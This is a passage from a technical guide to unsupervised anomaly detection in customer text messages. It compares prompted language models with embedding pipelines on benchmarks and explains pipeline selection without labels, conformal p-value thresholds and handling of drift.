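An operator can also show a language model some normal texts and ask how unusual a new one is, instead of computing distances. Xiao and Fan tried this with Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. Each prompt contained 100 normal texts and ten texts to score from 0 to 1. They told the model to look for differences in topic, intent, style, meaning and logic, but didn't name the anomaly.

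For comparison, they ran kNN and an autoencoder on embeddings from related versions of the same models, using 1,000 reference texts. The table shows the best score among the four embedding pipelines on each task.

| Task | Mistral, prompted | Llama 3, prompted | Best embedding pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.547 |
| SST2 review sentences | 0.821 | 0.809 | 0.556 |
| SMS spam | 0.729 | 0.865 | 0.928 |
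| Reuters | 0.560 | 0.500 | 0.958 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.313 | 0.441 | 0.619 |
| First DBpedia task | 0.447 | 0.458 | 0.891 |
| Average of all 12 tasks | 0.559 | 0.546 | 0.811 |

Prompting won only on the two collections of film reviews, and embedding pipelines won on the other ten tasks. Only Mistral won on both review collections. Xiao and Fan argue that a language model can already distinguish positive from negative sentiment, whereas embeddings may not clearly separate the two kinds of review.

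The prompted scores probably understate what even these small models can do. Llama 3 scored exactly 0.500 on IMDB, Reuters and the Web of Science abstracts, which would happen if it gave every text the same score. The prompts may have been too long. Film reviews in NLP-ADBench average 290 tokens, so 100 of them would take about 29,000 tokens. Xiao and Fan list a limit of 8,191 tokens for their LLaMA-3 embedding models and 32,768 for Mistral.

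Another possible cause is that the prompt forbade explanations. Yang, Nian and colleagues (2024) found in *AD-LLM* that Llama 3.1 8B, a similar model, gave every text a score of 0 unless it wrote its explanation before the score.

### Telling the model what to look for

Yang and colleagues gave the models no example texts. In one setting, the prompt named only the normal categories, such as sports and business, and in the other it also named the anomalous category. They used five datasets from NLP-ADBench, so the table can include the best older method for each.

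| Dataset | GPT-4o, normal named | GPT-4o, both named | DeepSeek-V3, normal named | DeepSeek-V3, both named | Best older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.933 | 0.929 | 0.910 | 0.927 | 0.923 |
| BBC News | 0.957 | 0.992 | 0.821 | 0.958 | 0.973 |
| Film reviews | 0.935 | 0.967 | 0.854 | 0.963 | 0.737 |
| N24News | 0.767 | 0.990 | 0.821 | 0.951 | 0.832 |
| SMS spam | 0.794 | 0.986 | 0.880 | 0.954 | 0.940 |

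Yang and colleagues write that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 consistently outperform the older methods. This is true of GPT-4o when the prompt names the anomaly. When the prompt gives only the normal categories, GPT-4o wins on two of the five datasets and DeepSeek-V3 on one. This comparison favors the older methods, because it uses the best one for each dataset, which is known only afterwards. LUNAR with OpenAI embeddings averages 0.819 over the five datasets, compared with 0.877 for GPT-4o given only the normal categories.

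Naming the anomaly in the prompt gives the model information that an unsupervised detector doesn't have. On N24News, this raises GPT-4o's score from 0.767 to 0.990. The anomalies are food stories, and the 23 normal categories include health, travel and style, so a model could reasonably treat a restaurant review as normal unless the prompt names food as the anomaly.

Even the names of the normal categories can reveal what counts as an anomaly. Normal film reviews are called "Positive" and normal text messages "Non-spam". The film review scores therefore can't be fairly compared with those of a detector that has only seen positive reviews. Xiao and Fan's test is fairer in this respect, because the model had to infer from examples that negative reviews were unusual.

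GPT-4o's score of 0.933 on AG News makes it unlikely that the dataset's categories were completely mixed up, even though the examples of world news discussed earlier looked like business stories. The prompt listed business as a normal category, so GPT-4o should have treated the anomalies as normal if most of them were really business stories. Some individual stories may still have the wrong label.

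An operator who can't name the anomalies can still describe normal text in more detail. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of the normal categories that it had written itself, its score rose from 0.767 to 0.879 on N24News and from 0.794 to 0.837 on SMS spam. The score changed little on AG News and BBC News.

Prompted models can also fail to return a usable score. Llama 3.1 sometimes repeated a sentence until it ran out of tokens, and safety filters occasionally blocked GPT-4o's answers. Yang and colleagues left these cases out of their results. A shop would need a rule for handling them, especially because the messages that trigger a safety filter may be the ones the shop most wants to catch.

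These tests used models from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are much stronger. The more recent test by Rodrigues and Vas, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 85.6% of out-of-scope requests, also named only the normal categories. A stronger model should understand sarcasm or an implied insult better, but it can't know whether the shop considers an angry refund request normal unless the prompt includes that information.

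Naming one kind of anomaly might also make a model less likely to detect others. A shop that asks a model to look for scams could miss the report of the fire. The tests in *AD-LLM* can't show whether this happens, because each dataset contains only one kind of anomaly.

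## Choosing a pipeline and setting the alarm threshold without labels

In a benchmark, the best pipeline is chosen by checking scores against labelled anomalies, which the online shop doesn't have. The shop needs another way to choose a pipeline. It also needs a threshold, because staff can't tell from a ranking alone which messages to read. The shop can use normal messages to set a threshold with a known false alarm rate, but it can't learn from them how many anomalies that threshold will catch.

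### What a fixed default costs

The simplest option is to take one pipeline that did well in benchmarks and keep it. Xiao and Fan's published scores give a rough estimate of how much detection performance this loses. Picking the best of their 330 pipelines separately for each of the 12 tasks gives an average AUROC of 0.920, while using kNN with text-embedding-3-large on every task gives 0.878.

The loss averages 0.042 but varies widely between tasks. On SMS spam, the default scores 0.780 and the best pipeline 0.954. On 20 Newsgroups, they score 0.625 and 0.746. Hindsight also slightly inflates the default's score.

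Using a default pipeline protects against a very bad choice. On the five NLP-ADBench datasets that Yang and colleagues used, picking one of the 16 candidate pipelines at random gives an average AUROC of 0.619. Always using LUNAR with OpenAI embeddings gives 0.819, and using the best pipeline for each dataset gives 0.850.

### A small labelled check set

Staff could label a random sample of messages. If 1% of messages are anomalous, a sample of 2,000 would contain about 20 anomalies. With so few, an AUROC near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.05, so staff could spot a pipeline that scores 0.4 but couldn't reliably tell 0.88 from 0.91. If the shop tried all 330 pipelines on these messages, the best score would probably be partly luck, so it is safer to compare three or four that did well elsewhere.

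The shop can also score last month's messages with four pipelines, have staff read the 50 highest-scoring messages from each, and count how many were worth reading. This takes at most 200 readings and measures precision on the kind of messages staff will review, but it can't find anomalies that all four pipelines miss.

### Synthetic anomalies

The shop could also make its own anomalies and see which pipeline detects them best. Fung, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data*, tested this idea on images. They split a small set of normal images in two, turned one part into artificial anomalies and kept the other as normal examples. They made the anomalies either by pasting a piece of an image elsewhere in the same image or by blending two normal images with an image generator. They then measured how well each candidate separated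 the artificial anomalies from the normal images.

The candidates were ten pretrained image models, each paired with a nearest-neighbour detector, so the test resembles choosing an embedding model for kNN. In seven of eight cases, artificial anomalies led to the same choice as real ones. However, the study covered 329 detection tasks, so each case must combine results from many tasks. Averaging across tasks removes errors that could mislead a shop choosing a model for a single inbox.

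Fung and colleagues also found that images from an unrelated collection were too easy to detect to help with selection. Mixing encyclopedia entries into the inbox would probably fail too, because nearly every pipeline would catch them. The shop could instead ask a language model to rewrite genuine refund requests so that each mentions an injury or contains a threat.

It would then choose the pipeline that best detects the anomalies it had thought of. *A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection* (2025), which studies sounds inside electric cars, gives this as the weakness of synthetic anomalies, since real ones may differ greatly from them. It also describes a common alternative for autoencoders, choosing the model with the lowest reconstruction error on normal data. This can select a model that detects nothing, as in the earlier example with three coordinates, where the widest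 bottleneck rebuilt every message perfectly.

### Agreement between detectors

Some selection methods use only the anomaly scores. *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) compared seven such methods on 39 datasets. The candidate models were 297 configurations of eight detectors.

Three of the strategies judge each candidate separately. One splits the anomaly scores into a high group and a low group and prefers candidates whose groups lie far apart. This can fail because a detector can separate the groups clearly but give the high scores to the wrong texts. None of the three did significantly better than picking a candidate at random, even though the splitting strategy used the true number of outliers, which an operator wouldn't know.

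The other four strategies select candidates that agree with the rest. They beat random choice but not an ordinary isolation forest, so running hundreds of candidates brought no benefit over running one isolation forest. The makeup of the pool may have contributed to this result, because isolation forests made up 81 of the 297 candidates and probably rank points similarly, which would make them look like the consensus.

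These results don't make an isolation forest a good default for text, because it has done poorly on several kinds of text embedding. Choosing a pipeline by agreement is also risky when detectors share a weakness. If four of five pipelines rank a cluster of scams as normal, the fifth will look wrong for flagging it. *Towards Unsupervised Validation of Anomaly-Detection Models* (Idan, 2024) reports accurate selection with a method modelled on how groups of people make decisions, so selection by agreement may still have room to improve.

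### Predicting scores from a partly filled table

Xiao and Fan propose to save work by testing only some pipelines and predicting the rest. For each dataset, they arrange the AUROC scores in a table with 33 rows for the embeddings and ten columns for the detectors. They found that these tables are nearly rank one, which means that each score is close to the product of one number for its embedding and one number for its detector:

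P(i, j) ≈ uᵢ × vⱼ

The method finds the values of u and v that best fit the known scores, then multiplies them to fill the gaps. The smallest case is a table with two rows and two columns. These are real scores from 20 Newsgroups, with one treated as unknown:

| | One-class SVM | kNN |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.559 | 0.599 |
| text-embedding-ada-002 | 0.608 | ? |

In a rank-one table, moving from GloVe to ada-002 multiplies every detector's score by the same factor, here 0.608/0.559, or 1.088. The predicted kNN score is therefore 0.599 × 1.088, or 0.652. The actual score is 0.746, the highest of all 330 pipelines on this dataset, so anyone relying on the prediction would have missed the best pipeline.

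Predictions from a larger table are usually more accurate, because many known scores determine each factor. When Xiao and Fan hid half of the entries at random, the mean error ranged from 2.5% on IMDB to 7.0% on SMS spam. With 70% hidden, it ranged from 5% to 15%.

Even the smaller errors are too large for choosing between good pipelines. On 20 Newsgroups, the mean error with half the entries hidden was 3.5%, or about 0.026 for a score of 0.74, while the six best pipelines are within 0.022 of each other. The predictions could still rule out weak pipelines, since scores on that dataset are as low as 0.410.

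A rank-one method also can't represent a detector that suits one embedding model and fails with another, however much data it has. It treats every score as a product of the two factors, so the same detector comes first with every embedding. On SMS spam with LLaMA-2 embeddings (trained with labels, last-token pooling), LOF scores 0.793 and ECOD scores 0.900. With text-embedding-3-large, LOF scores 0.863. From these three scores, the method would predict 0.98 for ECOD with text-embedding-3-large, but ECOD actually scores 0.269.

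A small percentage error is also less impressive than it sounds, because most AUROC scores lie between 0.5 and 1. A table of identical scores would be exactly rank one, but it would give no basis for choosing a pipeline.

The most important limitation for the shop is that the known entries are AUROC scores on the dataset in question, which can't be computed without labelled anomalies. A new inbox without labels therefore has no known entries. The method only saves computing time. On 20 Newsgroups, the prediction took 1.88 seconds and the actual evaluation took 85 minutes, so a shop with labels could run the evaluation overnight instead.

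### Asking a language model to choose

Yang and colleagues asked four language models to recommend one of the 16 pipelines for each of five datasets. The prompt described the dataset and included the abstracts of the papers behind each pipeline. It also named the anomalous category and gave examples from it, which an operator without labels couldn't do. Each model answered five times per dataset.

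They also asked each model five times with no information about the datasets or pipelines. The table gives the average AUROC of the recommended pipelines. For answers given without this information, the average covers each recommended pipeline's results on all five datasets.

| Model | With information | Without information | Most frequent choice with information |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 0.721 | 0.744 | OpenAI with LUNAR, 13 of 25 |
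| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.707 | 0.762 | OpenAI with ECOD, 16 of 25 |
| o1 | 0.625 | 0.669 | OpenAI with Deep SVDD, 11 of 25 |
| o3-mini | 0.595 | 0.612 | BERT with Deep SVDD, 10 of 25 |

Random choice would average 0.619, so o1 barely beat it and o3-mini did worse. All four models scored well below the 0.819 from always using LUNAR with OpenAI embeddings, although that choice benefits from hindsight.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the information improved the recommendations, but by these averages every model's recommendations were worse with it. The differences could be due to chance, since each model gave only five answers without the information. The explanations were no more useful. For AG News, o1-preview switched between LUNAR and ECOD and justified its choices with general remarks, such as that a method works well on high-dimensional data.

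These models date from 2024 and early 2025. A current model might choose better, partly because its training data may include the published benchmark results. In that case, its recommendation would mostly be a default the shop could look up itself.

### Setting the threshold from held-out normal text

Once the shop has a pipeline, it can set the threshold using normal messages alone:

1. Set aside 999 normal messages as a calibration set, and keep them out of the reference set.
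2. Score them with the finished detector.
3. Choose an acceptable false alarm rate, such as 5%, and use the 50th-highest score as the threshold. About 5% of normal messages will score above it.
4. Score a fresh batch of normal messages from later weeks and check that about 5% of them exceed the threshold.

The shop shouldn't use the reference messages to set the threshold. A detector usually gives lower scores to the texts it learned from than to new ones, so the threshold would be too low and cause too many false alarms. The fresh batch should come from later weeks because the detector will have to work on future messages.

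Anomalies in the calibration set cause the opposite problem by making the threshold too high. Suppose ten of the 999 messages are scams with the ten highest scores. With a target false alarm rate of 5%, the real rate is about 4%. With a target of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, which belongs to a scam, so any new scam that scores lower gets through. Staff should therefore read at least the highest-scoring calibration messages before the shop sets the threshold.

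### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value expresses the same comparison as a number for each message. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give low scores to outliers. For an anomaly score that is higher for stranger texts, their formula becomes

p = (1 + number of calibration texts that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

where n is the size of the calibration set. If 19 of the 999 calibration messages score at least as high as a new message, p is 20/1,000, or 0.02. Raising an alarm whenever p is at most 0.05 gives the same threshold as the procedure above.

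A normal message is guaranteed to have at most a 5% chance of getting a p-value of 0.05 or less, and likewise for any other level. This is because, if the new message comes from the same source as the calibration messages, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top 50.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the detector. A detector that assigned random scores would also have a false alarm rate of 5%, but it would catch only 5% of anomalies. A message's p-value is also not the probability that the message is normal, because that probability depends on how common anomalies are as well.

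The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the shop might have drawn. With one particular set, the true false alarm rate follows a Beta distribution, and Bates and colleagues give its exact form. For a target of 5%, the typical deviation is:

| Calibration messages | Standard deviation of the false alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 99 | 2.2 percentage points |
| 999 | 0.7 |
| 9,999 | 0.2 |

Stricter targets need more calibration messages. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so with 99 messages no p-value can fall below 0.01.

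Bates and colleagues also provide adjusted p-values for users who want more certainty about their own calibration set. With 1,000 calibration texts, the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. The guarantee then holds at every threshold at once for at least 90% of calibration sets, but the detector misses more anomalies.

### PyOD's contamination setting

The EmbeddingOD class in the PyOD library carries out the whole process. It embeds the texts, standardises the embeddings, optionally reduces them with PCA, and runs a detector (LUNAR by default). It can also store the reference embeddings, so the user doesn't pay a commercial service twice to embed the same texts.

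Its documentation overstates the evidence for some of these choices. It cites NLP-ADBench and TAD-Bench as evidence that two-step methods outperform end-to-end ones, but TAD-Bench tested no end-to-end methods. It also recommends PCA for kNN and LOF on embeddings with more than 1,000 dimensions, although PCA made LOF much worse on AG News in NLP-ADBench's test.

PyOD sets the threshold using contamination, its setting for the expected proportion of outliers in the dataset. The default of 0.1 places the threshold so that 10% of the reference texts score above it. The setting doesn't change the anomaly scores, only which of them count as alarms.

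If 3% of the messages in a mixed archive are anomalous, a value of 0.03 makes sense. If the reference set contains only normal text, the setting works as a target false alarm rate instead. The default then flags about 10% of the reference texts and usually a larger share of new normal texts.

A worked example in PyOD's *Layer 1* guide shows how this can go wrong. It fits kNN to four business sentences, each repeated 40 times, with contamination at 0.1. Each reference text has 39 exact copies at distance zero, so unless k is 40 or more, every reference score is zero and so is the threshold. As printed, the example would probably flag all four test sentences, including the two the guide marks as normal. The scores could still rank the test sentences correctly.

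EmbeddingOD can also convert scores into what PyOD calls the probability that a text is an outlier. Without labels or a known share of anomalies, the software cannot calculate the true probability, so the shop should treat this number as a rescaled score.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a detector catches 80% of anomalies and flags 5% of normal messages. Its precision depends on the share of messages that are anomalous, π:

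precision = 0.8π / (0.8π + 0.05(1 − π))

For 10,000 messages, this gives:

| Share of anomalies | Anomalies caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.8%, as in the AG News test set | 944 | 441 | 68% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |

Every row uses the same detector, with the same AUROC. When 1% of messages are anomalous, staff would read 575 messages to find 80 anomalies and would miss 20. For half the alarms to be correct at that share, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8% without lowering recall.

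When anomalies are rare, the number of alarms depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate. The shop can therefore choose its threshold based on how many alarms its staff can handle. If 1,000 messages arrive each day and staff can read 20 extra ones, the false alarm rate can be at most about 2%.

The shop can also control the share of flagged messages that are false alarms, without knowing how common anomalies are. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of a batch of m messages from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most αk/m, and flags the first k messages. Bates and colleagues prove that with conformal p-values, the expected value of this share is at most α.

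For example, with 10,000 messages, 999 calibration messages and α = 0.2, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, which a message gets by scoring higher than every calibration message. About ten normal messages will do so by chance. The procedure flags nothing at this p-value unless at least 50 messages have it, and if exactly 50 do, about ten of them, or 20%, should be false alarms.

This guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. It can hold even when the procedure flags nothing, which may happen if the detector is weak or the batch has very few anomalies.

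### When normal messages change

All of these guarantees assume that new normal messages come from the same source as the calibration messages, but a real inbox changes over time. If the shop starts selling bicycles, questions about brakes will score higher than anything in the calibration set, and the false alarm rate will climb above 5%.

The weekly number of alarms can give an early warning that incoming messages have changed. If the threshold flags 5% of normal messages and the shop receives 1,000 of them a week, it should expect about 50 false alarms. The standard deviation is about 10, which includes both chance variation between weeks and the error from calibrating the threshold on only 999 messages. A week with 90 alarms suggests such a change. The cause could be a new product, a wave of scams or a broken payment page that many customers report at once, so someone has to read a sample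 of the alarms to find out.

Combining p-values into one test for the whole week is harder. Fisher's test, a standard method, assumes the p-values are independent, but conformal p-values all depend on the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues show that when there are many messages of both kinds, and three times as many new messages as calibration messages, a Fisher test set to a 5% error rate raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time. They also give a correction.

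Some changes only alter the mix of familiar messages. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design, notes that researchers have extended conformal p-values to covariate shift. The usual approach is to reweight the calibration texts. If Portuguese mail grows from 2% to 10% of normal messages, each Portuguese calibration message counts five times as much and every other message counts slightly less. Reweighting can't help with the bicycles, because no calibration message resembles them.

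When new topics appear, the shop has to add recent normal messages to both the reference set and the calibration set, then recompute the threshold. It should check those messages first, because if it adds every recent message automatically, a scam campaign that lasts several weeks will become part of what the detector treats as normal.

### Replacing the embedding model

If the shop changes its embedding model but keeps the old reference embeddings, the shop may not get an error message. OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 and text-embedding-3-small both produce vectors of 1,536 numbers, so a kNN detector would still compute distances between them, but the scores would be meaningless.

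The shop therefore has to embed the reference and calibration messages again, fit the detector to the new vectors and set a new threshold. It can't reuse an old threshold of 0.6, because typical distances between texts may be quite different with the new model. The shop has to keep the original texts, not just their embeddings, to do this. At the roughly 0.25 seconds per text that Li and colleagues measured for OpenAI's service, embedding 12,000 messages again would take about 50 minutes.

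Smaller changes, such as a different pooling rule, length limit or text-cleaning method, can also shift the scores. After any of them, the shop should at least repeat the check on fresh normal messages.

The shop may also need to reconsider its detector, because one that worked well with the old model can fail with the new one. The shop can run both systems side by side for a few weeks, with thresholds set to the same false alarm rate, and have staff read the messages that only one of them flags.
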